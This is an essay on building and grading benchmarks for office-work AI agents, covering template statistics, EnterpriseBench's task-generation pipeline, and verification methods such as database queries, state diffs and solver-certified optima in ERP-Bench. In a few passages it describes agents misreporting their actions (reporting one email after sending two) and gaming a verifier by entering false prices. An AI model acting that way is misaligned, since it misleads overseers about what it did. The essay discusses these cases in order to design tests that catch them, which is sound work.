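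The calculation matters when using these templates to draw conclusions about office work in general, but it doesn't apply to the score on the 500 tasks themselves. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of the side effects that agents cause, makes this distinction. It has 201 tasks from 47 templates, and each model attempted each task once. The scores are exact for those tasks and runs, and the published intervals express uncertainty about the choice of templates.

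### Testing a set of templates

The simplest test is to count the tasks per template after filtering, because filters may remove most of the tasks from one template and none from another. Even when there are many templates, a few with very large numbers of tasks can dominate the score. The builder should publish a template label with every task so that others can repeat the count.

The labels also help to keep training and test tasks apart. For a training experiment in 2025, Vishwakarma and colleagues expanded their data to 1,000 tasks and split them four to one between training and testing. They don't mention separating the templates. If the same templates appear in both sets, the model practised the test's goals during training with other names in the blanks, and its score may overstate how well it would handle unfamiliar work.

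Error estimates should treat the template as the unit. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for such clustered standard errors, which adjusts to the correlation actually present in the results. Another way is to resample:

1. Draw templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the tasks of each template drawn, and compute the agent's success rate.
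3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* resamples whole groups 10,000 times. When it compares two models, it uses the same draws for both. Its intervals can be very wide. For one 30.3-point difference between task types, the interval runs from 9.7 to 53.1. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can also resample whole groups. EmailBench, by contrast, calculates its published intervals as if all 206 tasks were independent, as Singh and colleagues point out.

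Both methods need a reasonable number of templates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that clustered errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. A builder with ten templates should at least publish the success rate for each.

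Statistics can't reveal work that the templates leave out, so the builder has to ask people who do the job, preferably ones who didn't help write the templates. They can go through O\*NET's task list for their occupation, mark how often they perform each task, and add any that are missing. A current list is best because O\*NET added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations in release 31.0 alone.

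Such a review might find a gap in EnterpriseBench's human resources templates. At least half of the 26 duties that O\*NET lists for human resources specialists involve recruiting, such as interviewing applicants and checking references, but neither of the two published templates for the department does. One is the salary change, and the other is "Send an email requesting for leaves", which any employee might do.

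If the templates omit a duty that the records support, the builder should write a new template for it. A duty such as recruiting would need new records first, because the sandbox's listed sources include employees' résumés but no vacancies or applications. Other duties, such as conducting exit interviews, are impossible for an agent that can only read and write office records. The builder should name those duties when describing the benchmark, so that nobody assumes a high score in "HR" covers them.

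## From records and a goal to a finished task

Once the records and goal templates are ready, a program can turn them into tasks. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe this stage twice, as 14 lines of pseudocode (Algorithm 1) and as a seven-step account of how each task gets its ground truth. They also print the prompts. The two descriptions leave out different things. The seven steps never mention choosing a goal, and the pseudocode has no line for attaching evidence. Combined with the prompts, they amount to one procedure:

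| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick a department and a persona | Departments, and personas that experts wrote for each | An employee ID and a role |
| 2. Retrieve the context | Employee ID, department, kind of task | Records connected with that employee |
| 3. Choose a goal | Goal templates, department, kind of task | One template |
| 4. Extract entities and relations | Context, descriptions of the tools | The output expected from each tool |
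| 5. Split the goal | Goal, expected outputs, context | Subtasks, each with one tool and one data source |
| 6. Write a question for each subtask | Subtasks, expected outputs, context, persona | First-person questions with blanks |
| 7. Assemble the task | Everything so far | The task, the filled-in subtasks with their answers, a dependency graph and the ground truth |
| 8. Validate | Context, task, ground truth | A pass or a fail, with reasons |
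| 9. Rephrase after a fail | The same, plus the persona and the reasons | A new task and ground truth, which go back to step 8 |

GPT-4o did all the generation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a final quality assessment. It is unclear whether Claude did step 8 or judged the tasks after the loop ended. Each task took about 80 seconds, so 500 would take around 11 hours. A builder today would use stronger models, but they wouldn't remove the procedure's main weaknesses, which come from what each step receives and passes on.

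The full wording of the published task about urgent issues is "Can you show me the ticket IDs for urgent issues I'm involved with?" To follow it through the procedure, suppose that Deniz is again the persona and that the log now contains these four (invented) tickets:

| Ticket | Raised by | Handled by | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-14 | Deniz | Lena | urgent |
| T-22 | Mara | Deniz | urgent |
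| T-31 | Ivo | Deniz | normal |
| T-40 | Mara | Lena | urgent |

### Retrieving the context and choosing the goal

The pipeline picks a department at random, then samples one of its personas. It fetches text records, such as tickets, by ID, queries tables with generated database code, and searches PDFs with ColPali, a model that matches questions to images of pages.

Deniz's ID appears in two columns of the log. A retriever that searches both returns T-14, T-22 and T-31. If it searches only the "handled by" column, T-14 never reaches GPT-4o, and the ground truth will be T-22 alone. Step 8 can't catch this mistake, because the validating model compares the answer with the same incomplete context. The builder therefore has to test retrieval separately, for example by comparing the number of times an employee's ID occurs in the full log with the number of rows retrieved.

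T-40 is absent from the context either way, since it has nothing to do with Deniz. This makes the generator's job easier than the agent's. GPT-4o could answer correctly by listing every urgent ticket in its context, whereas an agent searching the whole log has to work out that T-40 doesn't belong. The advantage of working in reverse is that a model can produce the answer to a task it might fail to solve. The drawback is that GPT-4o never sees the ticket most likely to expose a badly worded question.

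Algorithm 1 then chooses a goal by department and kind of task. This step doesn't take the context as input, so the goal may not suit the records. If Deniz had no urgent tickets, the pipeline could still choose a template about urgent tickets. GPT-4o might then correctly write a task whose answer is "none", or it might treat T-31 as urgent. The algorithm has no step that rejects a persona and template that don't fit together, but one would be easy to add, because a database query before the first model call can show whether the template has any matching rows.

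### Extracting entities and splitting the goal

In the seven-step account, a language model now extracts entities and relations. For Deniz, the useful ones are:

- **Entities:** Deniz, T-14, T-22, T-31.
- **Relations:** Deniz raised T-14; Deniz handles T-22; Deniz handles T-31.
- **Properties:** T-14 and T-22 are urgent; T-31 is not.

The printed instructions for this step don't require any of that. Under them, GPT-4o writes down what each tool's output "should look like" for this context, so relations are recorded only as columns in those imagined outputs. If GPT-4o describes the help-desk tool's output as a list of ticket IDs and priorities, the extract doesn't distinguish between raising a ticket and handling it. Later steps can recover that distinction because they also receive the context, but then the extraction has contributed little.

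Next, GPT-4o splits the goal into subtasks, each of which may build on the result of the one before it. Because the agent can't see the context that GPT-4o has, the prompt requires the first subtasks to fetch whatever the later ones need. The agent always knows the employee's ID, but it has to look up a product or customer ID unless the goal states it.

A reasonable split for Deniz is:

| Subtask | Tool | Answer | Evidence |
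|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which tickets have I raised? | Help-desk reader | T-14 | "Raised by" in row T-14 |
| 2. Which tickets am I handling? | Help-desk reader | T-22, T-31 | "Handled by" in rows T-22 and T-31 |
| 3. Which of these are urgent? | None, or a general call to a language model | T-14, T-22 | "Priority" in all three rows |

The third subtask doesn't fit the rule of one tool and one data source well, because it needs no new data. GPT-4o could instead ask for urgent tickets in each of the first two subtasks and combine the results, which might leave only two subtasks. Deniz's request could therefore be classed as easy or hard depending on how a model divided it, because Vishwakarma and colleagues class tasks with fewer than three subtasks as easy and the rest as hard. In their 2025 tests, an agent built on GPT-4o that alternated between reasoning and tool calls scored 0.39 on easy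 tasks and 0.21 on hard ones. Counting the tool calls in a solution that someone has run would be a better measure of difficulty.

No tool is listed for client and vendor records, which also matters here because every subtask needs a tool and 30 of the 500 tasks are about managing clients and vendors.

### Assembling the task, the answer and the graph

GPT-4o next writes a question for each subtask in the persona's voice, leaving blanks for details such as a product or a device. In one further call, it rewords the goal as the task, fills the blanks from the context, answers each subtask, links the subtasks in a graph, and writes the ground truth for the whole task.

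According to the seven-step account, each subtask also gets a link to the sentences or snippets that support its answer, but the prompt's output format has no field for these links. For each subtask, GPT-4o returns the subgoal, question, answer, data source and a one-sentence explanation naming the tool. A reviewer could see that T-14 came from the ticket log, but not from which row or column. That hardly matters with four tickets, but an answer from "the emails" could have come from any of several thousand. I'd add a field for record IDs so that a program can check that each record exists and contains the value in the answer.

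The dependency graph shows which subtasks need the results of others. In the prompt's notation, Deniz's graph is:

1, 2 → 3

The agent can look up the raised and handled tickets in either order, but it needs both lists before it can pick out the urgent ones. GPT-4o draws the graph by judgement in the same call that writes the answers, so a misunderstanding of the task is likely to affect both the graph and the answers.

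*ToolSpace* offers a way to find dependencies without a model's judgement. Its pipeline takes pairs of consecutive tool calls from recorded runs and applies fixed rules:

- A **data** link exists if the second call uses a value from the first call's output and the field types match.
- A **state** link exists if the first call changes an object, and the second reads or changes the same object.
- A **retry** link exists if the first call returns an error, and the run then succeeds with a different tool.

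The pipeline weights each link by the fraction of the first call's occurrences that the second call directly followed, and drops links with low weights. It doesn't link two calls just because both contain "limit = 10", since the second 10 didn't come from the first call's output. Agents trained on tasks built from these links did better than agents trained with links that a model had judged.

These rules compare only neighbouring calls, so they miss an email address that an agent looks up and uses two calls later. For a single task, a builder can apply another of the pipeline's requirements, that every input to a tool must come from the task's wording, the starting state or an earlier output. This check needs an executed sequence of calls, which EnterpriseBench's printed procedure doesn't include.

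### How a relation fixes the answer

Let *U* be the set of urgent tickets, *R* the tickets Deniz raised and *H* the tickets Deniz handles. From the log,

*U* = {T-14, T-22, T-40}, *R* = {T-14}, *H* = {T-22, T-31}

The ground truth then depends on which relation the wording expresses:

| Wording | Set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent issues I've raised | *U* ∩ *R* | T-14 |
| Urgent issues I'm handling | *U* ∩ *H* | T-22 |
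| Urgent issues I'm involved with | *U* ∩ (*R* ∪ *H*) | T-14, T-22 |
| Urgent issues I raised and am handling myself | *U* ∩ *R* ∩ *H* | none |

All four questions are based on the same log, and a person skimming them might take the first three for paraphrases, so rewording is the riskiest thing the model does. The published task may have come from the IT template about "my" tickets with "high" priority on a given date, though Vishwakarma and colleagues don't say so. If it did, the rewording changed "my" to "I'm involved with" and "high" to "urgent", and dropped the date, and any of these changes could alter the answer.

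"Involved with" could also include work that the ticket log doesn't record. If Deniz had spent an hour in a chat helping Lena with T-40, most colleagues would say Deniz was involved with it. Ruling out such help would require searching the chats and emails, but the published task lists only the tool that reads help-desk tickets. Asking for "urgent tickets that I raised or am handling" would leave only one answer.

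A builder who wants to keep the natural wording can store the intended meaning beside it as a database query, such as

priority = urgent AND (raised_by = Deniz OR handled_by = Deniz)

The query runs on the whole log, so it has to exclude T-40 and doesn't depend on what the retriever found. Reviewers can also compare its exact conditions with the English and, if they disagree about what "involved with" means, identify where they differ.

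### Expected outputs and real ones

Neither Algorithm 1 nor the prompts show a tool being run while GPT-4o generates a task. Vishwakarma and colleagues mention as a limitation that human experts have to verify intermediate steps, but they don't say which steps or whether the experts ran the tools.

The help-desk reader shows why it matters. According to its description, it finds an issue raised by one employee "and handled by" another, or searches by meaning. It isn't clear whether the tool accepts one ID without the other. If it does, Deniz's agent can make the two lookups in the table of subtasks. If it needs both, the agent can find T-14 by ID only by supplying Lena's, which the task doesn't mention. Supplying Deniz's ID twice would return nothing, since Deniz hasn't both raised and handled any ticket. The agent would then have to search by meaning. If asked what the output should look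 like, GPT-4o would probably produce a table with T-14 and T-22 in it, but a real call would show whether the tool accepts a single ID.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, avoid this problem by running the tools before any question exists. Their pipeline produces training data with 373 working tools for web search, finance, biology, medicine and academic research:

1. The pipeline draws a starting topic, such as the drug erlotinib, along with 15 to 50 tools and a few sample questions that suggest possible forms.
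2. Claude 4 Sonnet investigates the topic with up to six rounds of real tool calls, and the pipeline saves the outputs.
3. The same model writes a question and an answer based on those outputs.
4. The question guides another investigation, and a new question replaces it. After three rounds, the pipeline keeps the last question.

Every fact in the answer should therefore come from a tool the agent will also have. Chen and colleagues call this grounding by construction, which is fair with regard to the tools. They also write that the traces strictly entail the tasks, which is too strong because a language model still writes both the question and the answer. For example, if the saved outputs contained only the tickets Deniz raised, the model could still ask about tickets Deniz is "involved with" and give T-14 as the full answer.

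Their filtering suggests that such mismatches may be common, but doesn't prove it. To collect worked examples for training, they had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt tasks from a pool of 114,000. They kept only the attempts whose answers matched the reference, which left 48,000. Some of the other tasks were presumably sound but too hard for that model, while others may have had wrong or incomplete reference answers. Discarding both kinds is fine for training data, but a benchmark builder has to tell them apart, because discarding every task that a model fails would remove the hard tasks along with the faulty ones.

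A builder can also have a model propose a solution and then run it. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for training tasks set in the retail and airline service desks of τ-bench. A model writes an instruction and the actions that should fulfil it. A program carries out the actions in the simulated environment and records what changed, and other programs check the run against the service desk's rules. Several models then decide by majority vote whether the changes match the instruction. Running the proposed solution is probably the easiest repair for EnterpriseBench's procedure, since the prompts could stay mostly the same. The pipeline would run the tool calls for each subtask and compare their outputs with the proposed answers.

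### The draft that nobody validated

Steps 8 and 9 form a loop. A model assesses the task and its ground truth against a seven-question checklist. If the task fails, a model rewrites it and the loop repeats, up to a maximum number of rounds that the paper doesn't give. Vishwakarma and colleagues write in the main text that the loop continues until the task passes, but in Algorithm 1 it can end without a pass.

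Suppose the maximum is three and Deniz's task keeps failing:

| Round | Draft validated | Result | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | fail | write the second draft |
| 2 | second | fail | write the third draft |
| 3 | third | fail | write the fourth draft |
| After the loop | none | – | return the fourth draft |

The algorithm returns the fourth draft without validating it. The draft may be fine, since it was written to fix the last known fault, but it comes from a task that has already failed three times, and the pseudocode doesn't distinguish it from a task that passed on the first try. The later quality assessment and expert review may catch any remaining fault. The better solution is to validate the fourth draft after the loop and discard the task if it fails.

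Prabhakar and colleagues also limit their loop, to three rounds of feedback for retail tasks and five for airline tasks, but they accept only tasks that pass. With feedback, 70% of attempts produced an accepted task, compared with 28% without it. Rewriting is well worth the effort, but 30% of attempts still failed. The failure rate for office tasks could be quite different, but if it were similar, an algorithm that always returns a draft would return many unvalidated ones.

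The rewriting step in EnterpriseBench has another weakness. It replaces the task and the ground truth but leaves the subtasks and the graph unchanged. Suppose the validating model flags "involved with" as too vague. The rewritten task is to find "urgent tickets assigned to me", and the new ground truth is correctly T-22. But subtask 1 is still to find the tickets Deniz raised, the graph still feeds its answer into subtask 3, and subtask 3 still lists T-14. This is artifact drift within a single task. It could also affect the experiments in which Vishwakarma and colleagues gave agents a correct plan for each task, if those plans came from the subtasks. The pipeline should redo steps 5 to 7 whenever a rewrite changes what the task requires.

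### Search tasks, changes and refusals

Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 325 (65%) are search tasks, 150 (30%) change records and 25 (5%) are unanswerable. Algorithm 1 considers the task type when retrieving the context and choosing the goal, but then treats all three types the same way. The prompts suit search tasks best because the answer to a search task is in the records.

A task that changes records has no such answer waiting for it. Take the introduction's request to create a GitHub repository and notify the manager, Rohit Kapoor. The repository doesn't exist yet, and neither does the email. The records supply only the people and their addresses. In the worked run that Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate, the agent takes these steps:

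1. Create the repository.
2. Look up the sender by employee ID.
3. Look up Rohit Kapoor by name.
4. Draft the email with a language model.
5. Send it to the address from step 3.

The paper doesn't include a dependency graph for this run, but a sensible one would be 2, 3 → 4 and 1, 3, 4 → 5. The arrow from 1 to 5 is easy to overlook because step 5 doesn't use any output from step 1. But if the agent sends the email first and then fails to create the repository, it has told the manager something false. The data and state rules in *ToolSpace* would also miss this link, because the two steps don't touch the same object either.

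The builder also has to decide which details of the result matter. In the illustrated run, the email's subject is "New Project Approval", although the employee asked only to announce a repository and nobody has approved anything. The request specifies the repository's name and the recipient, and implies that the message should mention the repository, but it leaves the subject and most of the wording open. For this kind of task, the ground truth should be a list of conditions on the final state rather than a reference email, because other wordings would also be acceptable.

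Tasks that change records usually need more tools than search tasks. The three published search tasks list one tool each, and the two that change records list two and three tools. But the reported average across the benchmark is three. If every search task used one tool, the other tasks would need to average nearly seven. The published examples may be unusually simple, or the average may count tool calls rather than distinct tools.

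Unanswerable tasks are requests that the persona has no permission to make. They have to start from a record that exists but that the persona can't access. Suppose that staff may open only the tickets they raised or handle. If Deniz asks "Who is handling T-40?", the agent should refuse, even though the log contains the answer, Lena. If Mara asks the same question, the agent should answer, because she raised the ticket. Including both versions helps distinguish an agent that respects the access rules from one that can't find T-40 at all.

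The main procedure can't easily produce such tasks. It starts from the persona's own records, so T-40 wouldn't be in the context. One checklist question is also whether the employee is authorized to see the data. A forbidden request should fail that check, and the rewriting model would then be instructed to turn it into a permitted one. Either the 25 unanswerable tasks reached the benchmark some other way, or the validating model let them through. Vishwakarma and colleagues don't describe another way. A builder who follows their procedure will need to add a separate route that picks a forbidden record on purpose, confirms in the software that access fails, and omits the authorization question.

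### Joining short tasks into longer ones

Long tasks are hard to generate in one go, because a mistake in any step spoils the whole. Prabhakar and colleagues build them from short ones that have already passed validation, in a procedure they call reverse task recombination:

1. Select several validated tasks that belong to the same persona.
2. Put their actions in sequence and combine their expected outputs.
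3. Test the combined actions against the rules again, since two acceptable tasks may conflict. For example, a customer can't both cancel an order and return it.
4. Have a model write one new instruction that covers everything.
5. Have the judging models compare the new instruction with the combined actions and outputs.

The procedure doesn't recheck that each action is well formed and runs, because every action passed that check in its original task. This saves time, but an earlier action may have changed something that a later one depends on. The rule tests detect such a conflict only if a rule covers it; otherwise, the judges have to notice it. Running the whole sequence from the starting state would be safer, and in a simulated office it takes very few resources.

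The method would work for EnterpriseBench too. Combining Deniz's question about urgent tickets with a task to email Lena for an update on T-14 would make a believable piece of work. The rules also allow the question to be combined with a task to request leave, since both belong to the same persona. A model can write a fluent sentence containing both requests, but an agent that completes them has done two short tasks rather than one long one. For a benchmark of long tasks, the builder should require at least one arrow in the dependency graph to run from one of the original tasks to the other, as it does when the agent has to find T-14 before it knows whom to email.

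## Fixing the correct answer and the test for it

A task needs both a correct answer and a way to recognise that answer in an agent's output. Suppose Deniz asks "Which urgent tickets have I raised or am I handling?" and the only correct answer is T-14 and T-22. An agent might reply "T-14 and T-22", "tickets 14 and 22" or "T-14, T-22 and T-31". A test that requires the exact text of the ground truth fails "tickets 14 and 22", even though it is correct, while one that only checks for the two IDs passes the list that wrongly includes T-31.

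The test can also change which agent looks best. Rana and Ivanov cite work in which stronger tests altered 40.9% of the leaderboard rankings on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug repairs, and 24.4% of those on SWE-bench Verified.

Builders have four main options. They can have a model grade the written answer, compute the answer with a database query, or compare the state of the environment before and after the agent's work. They can also use a solver to certify the best possible result and check whether the agent reached it.

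### Grading a written answer with a model

EnterpriseBench grades every task with a model. GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the result from 1 to 5 against a rubric, following Prometheus 2, an open-source language model that specializes in grading text. If the task changes data, the system first reads back the affected record, and the grader scores what it now contains. For a salary change, the grader judges whether the employee's record shows the new amount.

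The read-back is a good idea because an agent can't pass just by reporting success. But a program could check whether the salary equals $150,000, so asking a model to rate it on a five-point scale only adds room for error. The read-back also misses unwanted changes to other records. If the agent also changed a colleague's salary, the first employee's record would still look right.

In search tasks, the reference answer is the weak point. The ground-truth prompt instructs GPT-4o to be precise but also to give "detailed, contextual explanations". For Deniz's request, GPT-4o might write a paragraph about who raised each ticket and why it matters. An agent that correctly replies "T-14 and T-22" could then lose marks for omitting details Deniz never requested. Storing the required facts separately from the explanation and giving the grader only the facts would avoid this.

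In 2025, Vishwakarma and colleagues had both graders score 40 agents, which combined five models, two software frameworks (LangChain and DSPy) and four ways of planning. The two graders' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.06. These are some of them:

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in DSPy, no planning | 0.19 | 0.25 |
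| GPT-4o in DSPy, step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| o1-mini in LangChain, reasoning between tool calls | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DSPy, correct plan supplied | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| o1-mini in DSPy, correct plan supplied | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Small differences between graders can still change a conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning improved the GPT-4o agent's score by 0.13 when GPT-4 graded it, but made almost no difference when Gemini did. Similar averages also don't show that the graders agreed on individual tasks, since two graders can each pass 30% of the tasks without passing any of the same ones.

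Human graders judged the o1-mini agent in LangChain on 100 tasks and found 31% correct, which is lower than either model's score on the full 500. Chance could explain much of that gap, since the standard error for 100 tasks is about 4.6 percentage points. The figures also may not measure the same thing, because the paper doesn't explain how a mark from 1 to 5 becomes a score from 0 to 1. The marks can't just be divided by five, since the lowest possible score would then be 0.2 and one agent scored 0.03. If the conversion gives partial credit, an agent could score 0.35 without getting any task fully right.

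The kind of grading seems to affect scores more than the choice of grader. The paper also gives F1 scores, which usually measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. On human resources tasks, an agent built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score of 0.12 but scored 0.47 when GPT-4 graded it.

### Querying the database

A query avoids these disputes when the answer is a number or a list of records. Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EntWorld*, built 1,756 tasks for six open-source business systems in this way, including a customer database, a help desk and an inventory of IT equipment. Their pipeline works from each system's database schema:

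1. A program finds the tables that contain data, and a language model describes the purpose and key fields of each.
2. The program reads the explicit links between tables. Where a table has none, the model infers links from column names and data types. The program keeps an inferred link only if a trial query across both tables returns results.
3. The model writes task templates. Each has a request in English and Chinese, a query in SQL (the standard database language) and blanks for the particulars.
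4. The program fills the blanks with values from the database.
5. It runs the finished query and keeps the task only if the query works and returns something. If a query changes data, the program counts the affected rows and then undoes the change.

Anyone can rerun the query on the full database and get the same result.

Rana and Ivanov object that EntWorld's tasks mostly involve retrieving information and rarely require planning. The objection is fair, since the paper's appendix describes all 1,756 tasks as information retrieval and its conclusion leaves tasks that change records to future work. The undo step and the promised "state-transition" checks therefore describe what the pipeline could do, and a high score is no evidence that an agent can safely edit a customer's record.

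Running a query also can't show that it matches the request. One task asks for the number of imported entities of type "sys_import_lead_dev" with status "Import_Finished". The agent found an import labelled "Lead" and "Complete", counted five names and answered 5, which was wrong. Mo and colleagues blame the agent for misreading the page. But the agent noted that neither database code appeared on the page, so it had to guess what the codes meant. The query may have been correct and the task's wording still unfair.

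The requirement that a query return something is also weaker than it sounds, because a counting query always returns one row, even if the count is 0. One task asks how many roles have the name "admin", and its accepted answer is 0. An agent could give that answer whether it searched properly or in the wrong place.

### Comparing the state before and after

For tasks that change something, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action, the effect of that action and what the agent observes. It scores whether the agent completes the task correctly, whether it duplicates an effect and whether its report is true. For example, an agent that gets no clear confirmation might send an email twice and then report sending only one.

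Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, show how to test the effect. Their benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program saves the database tables before and after each run, then lists every row that the agent added, deleted or changed. The builder writes assertions about that list. In their format, the request to create a GitHub repository and notify Rohit Kapoor would need two:

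| Kind of change | Record | Conditions | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Repository | The name is "EnterpriseBench" | 1 |
| Added | Email | The recipient is Rohit Kapoor and the text mentions "EnterpriseBench" | 1 |

The builder also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of creation. Any other change fails the task, so an agent that sends two emails or deletes an old repository doesn't pass. Pysklo and colleagues prefer this to comparing an agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, because a different sequence may work equally well.

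*AgentSkiller* (2026) is more lenient about extra changes. It compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution and requires all the mandatory ones, but permits others if they are valid. An agent that creates the repository and also adds a sensible description would pass, but so could one that notifies people who had no need to know. For office tasks, the strict rule seems the better default because unrequested emails and edits affect other people, and the builder can list harmless extras as exceptions.

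Comparing states usually can't show whether an agent read a file, because reading usually doesn't change the state. One of Agent-Diff's tasks is to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and read the other. If the remaining file mentions Argentina, the agent should tag it "Latin_America". An agent that adds the tag without opening the file produces the same final state as one that reads it. To test the reading, a builder could make the right tag depend on a fact that only the file contains.

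A check of the final state may also miss what the agent tells the user. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business cases and compares the final database with a reference state in every one. In 30 of them, a written yes-or-no criterion also checks for something the agent's last message must contain. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses validators that query the system after tasks that change records and, for lookups, extract the answer from the agent's final message.

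Using a reference state is also difficult when several outcomes are correct. The builder has to either word the task so that only one outcome is correct or write a test that accepts every correct outcome.

### Deriving everything from one specification

Anchor, the pipeline that Rana and Ivanov presented in May 2026, recognises all of them by testing against rules and an optimum. It also addresses artifact drift at its origin. In both EntWorld and Agent-Diff, a model writes the request and the query or assertions side by side, so they can still drift apart. Anchor produces every part of the task from a single specification:

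1. An expert describes a type of work: the records involved, the decisions to make, the rules, the goal (such as spending as little as possible) and the actions that the software allows.
2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program. This is a set of variables for the decisions, conditions that they must satisfy and a quantity to minimize or maximize.
3. A program draws particulars at random within set ranges, such as customers, prices, stock and deadlines.
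4. A solver, Google's CP-SAT, searches for a solution. It either rejects the case or certifies that no solution is better than the one it found.
5. Four generators use the solved case to write the instruction, fill the business software with the starting data, turn the solution into a script and produce the verifier.

A specification *S*<sub>θ</sub> with particulars θ generates the instruction *I*<sub>θ</sub>, the environment *E*<sub>θ</sub>, the oracle solution *x*\*<sub>θ</sub> and the verifier *V*<sub>θ</sub>. If an expert changes a deadline rule in *S*, all four change.

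One of the easy tasks shows what the solver does. Four customers have ordered 32 sound-insulating panels in total, for delivery in six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the company requires a margin of at least 28.7% on any new supply. The purchasing records offer four ways to get more:

| Supplier's offer | Delivery | Minimum order | Price per panel |
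|---|---|---|---|
| Express air | 3 days | 3 | $380.63 |
| Priority shuttle | 6 days | 11 | $278.72 |
| Scheduled freight | 12 days | 9 | $253.30 |
| Bulk container | 18 days | 18 | $143.53 |

Freight and bulk delivery would arrive too late. Buying only by express air would leave a margin of (442.85 − 380.63) / 442.85, or about 14%. The priority shuttle would leave 37%, but its minimum order is 11 panels and the company is only five short. The solver plans to buy 11 panels for $3,065.92 and use them for the two smaller orders, of four and seven. The two larger orders come from stock, which leaves six panels in the warehouse.

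### ERP-Bench

Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to build ERP-Bench, a benchmark of purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an open-source ERP (enterprise resource planning) system. Companies use ERP systems to record their orders, stock and invoices. Ten freelance practitioners, each with at least five years of ERP experience, gave about 20 hours of interviews and another 20 hours of task review. That work produced 29 workflow patterns, from which the pipeline generated 300 tasks in about 11 minutes.

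The 40 hours include only the experts' time. Engineers also had to write the constraint program and the generators, which Rana and Ivanov describe as part of the main effort the method requires. Generating another task takes almost no work, but 300 tasks from 29 patterns count for less than 300 independent tasks, for the same reason as with goal templates.

The pipeline rejected 732 sets of particulars while producing those 300 tasks. Simple checks removed 275 before the solver ran, and the solver stage removed 457. The main text attributes the 457 to the solver running out of time, but an appendix lists 408 solver results as "infeasible" and only 59 as "unknown". An infeasible case has no solution, but a case that takes too long may have one that is hard to find. Discarding many slow cases would make the benchmark easier than the ranges of prices and deadlines suggest, though it wouldn't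 make any accepted task unsolvable.

### Accepting every correct final state

The solver returns one best plan, but there may be many. In Rana and Ivanov's example, two customers each order ten units of a product and the warehouse has five in stock. Two suppliers offer the remaining 15 at the same price and with the same delivery time. The agent can buy from either supplier and give the stock to either customer, so there are four equally good outcomes even before counting different order dates. A verifier that compares the final state with the solver's own plan would reject three of those four.

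Anchor's verifier checks that the final state obeys the rules, then compares what the agent spent with the certified minimum, so the agent doesn't have to follow the solver's plan. The same approach would suit simpler tasks. For example, if Deniz asks the agent to book a meeting with Lena on a day when both are free, the test should accept any such day.

The reward, out of 100, combines three percentages: *c* for the rules that the result satisfies, *o* for how close it comes to the optimum, and *h* for traceability, meaning that new records link to the orders they serve. Certain tasks score zero if the agent leaves the relevant records untouched. Otherwise,

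reward = 0.25*c* if the result breaks any rule

reward = 0.25*c* + 0.60*o* + 0.15*h* if it breaks none

When the aim is to spend as little as possible, *o* falls exponentially with the overspend:

*o* = 100 × exp(−5 × (amount spent − minimum) / minimum)

An agent that obeys every rule, links its records properly and spends 10% too much gets an *o* of about 61 and a reward of about 76. If it breaks one rule out of 60, its reward is just under 25, even if it spends the minimum. Such weights are a matter of judgement, so the separate success rates are easier to interpret than the average reward. In the paper's main results, which include models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents obeyed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and reached the optimum in 17.4%.

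The verifier calculates spending from the suppliers' listed prices and ignores the price the agent enters in a purchase order. Otherwise, an agent could appear to save money by entering a lower price. A separate rule requires the entered price to match the listed one, so an agent that enters a false price also loses marks. Any test that relies on a field the agent can edit needs similar protection.

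### Four checks and the error they miss

Rana and Ivanov check the finished tasks in four ways.

| Check | Result | Fault that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run a do-nothing agent | Zero on all 300 tasks | The starting state already earns marks |
| Replay the oracle solution | Full marks on all 300 tasks | The environment, solution and verifier disagree |
| Have a model cross-read the specification and all four parts | Mismatches go back for repair at the source | The instruction states a rule that the verifier never checks |
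| Raise an alarm if a result obeys the rules and beats the optimum | No alarm in 16,159 agent trials | The program is wrong or the verifier has a gap |

These results are strong evidence that the parts agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that the tasks represent the business correctly. Suppose that the panel company requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $3,000 (an invented rule), and that the expert forgot to mention it. The solver's plan spends $3,065.92 without approval. A do-nothing agent still scores zero, and the oracle solution still gets full marks because the verifier has no approval rule either. A model that compares the parts finds no mismatch, since all of them omit the rule. The alarm does not go off, because adding the rule could only make the best plan harder to achieve.

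The opposite mistake can also go undetected. If the specification contains a rule that the company doesn't have, an agent may find a cheaper plan that real staff would approve. The verifier marks that plan as a violation, and the alarm doesn't go off because it covers only results that obey every rule. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that the parts can be fully consistent with each other and still share a mistaken model of the business. They also mention unclear wording and default settings in Odoo that the specification doesn't anticipate. Someone who knows the work, preferably not the person who supplied the rules, has to compare them with real practice.

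Anchor also suits only work whose rules and results can be expressed in a formal program. Rana and Ivanov exclude negotiation, persuasion and decisions based on tacit judgement, and acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. The pipeline generates starting data to fit each task instead of using existing records.

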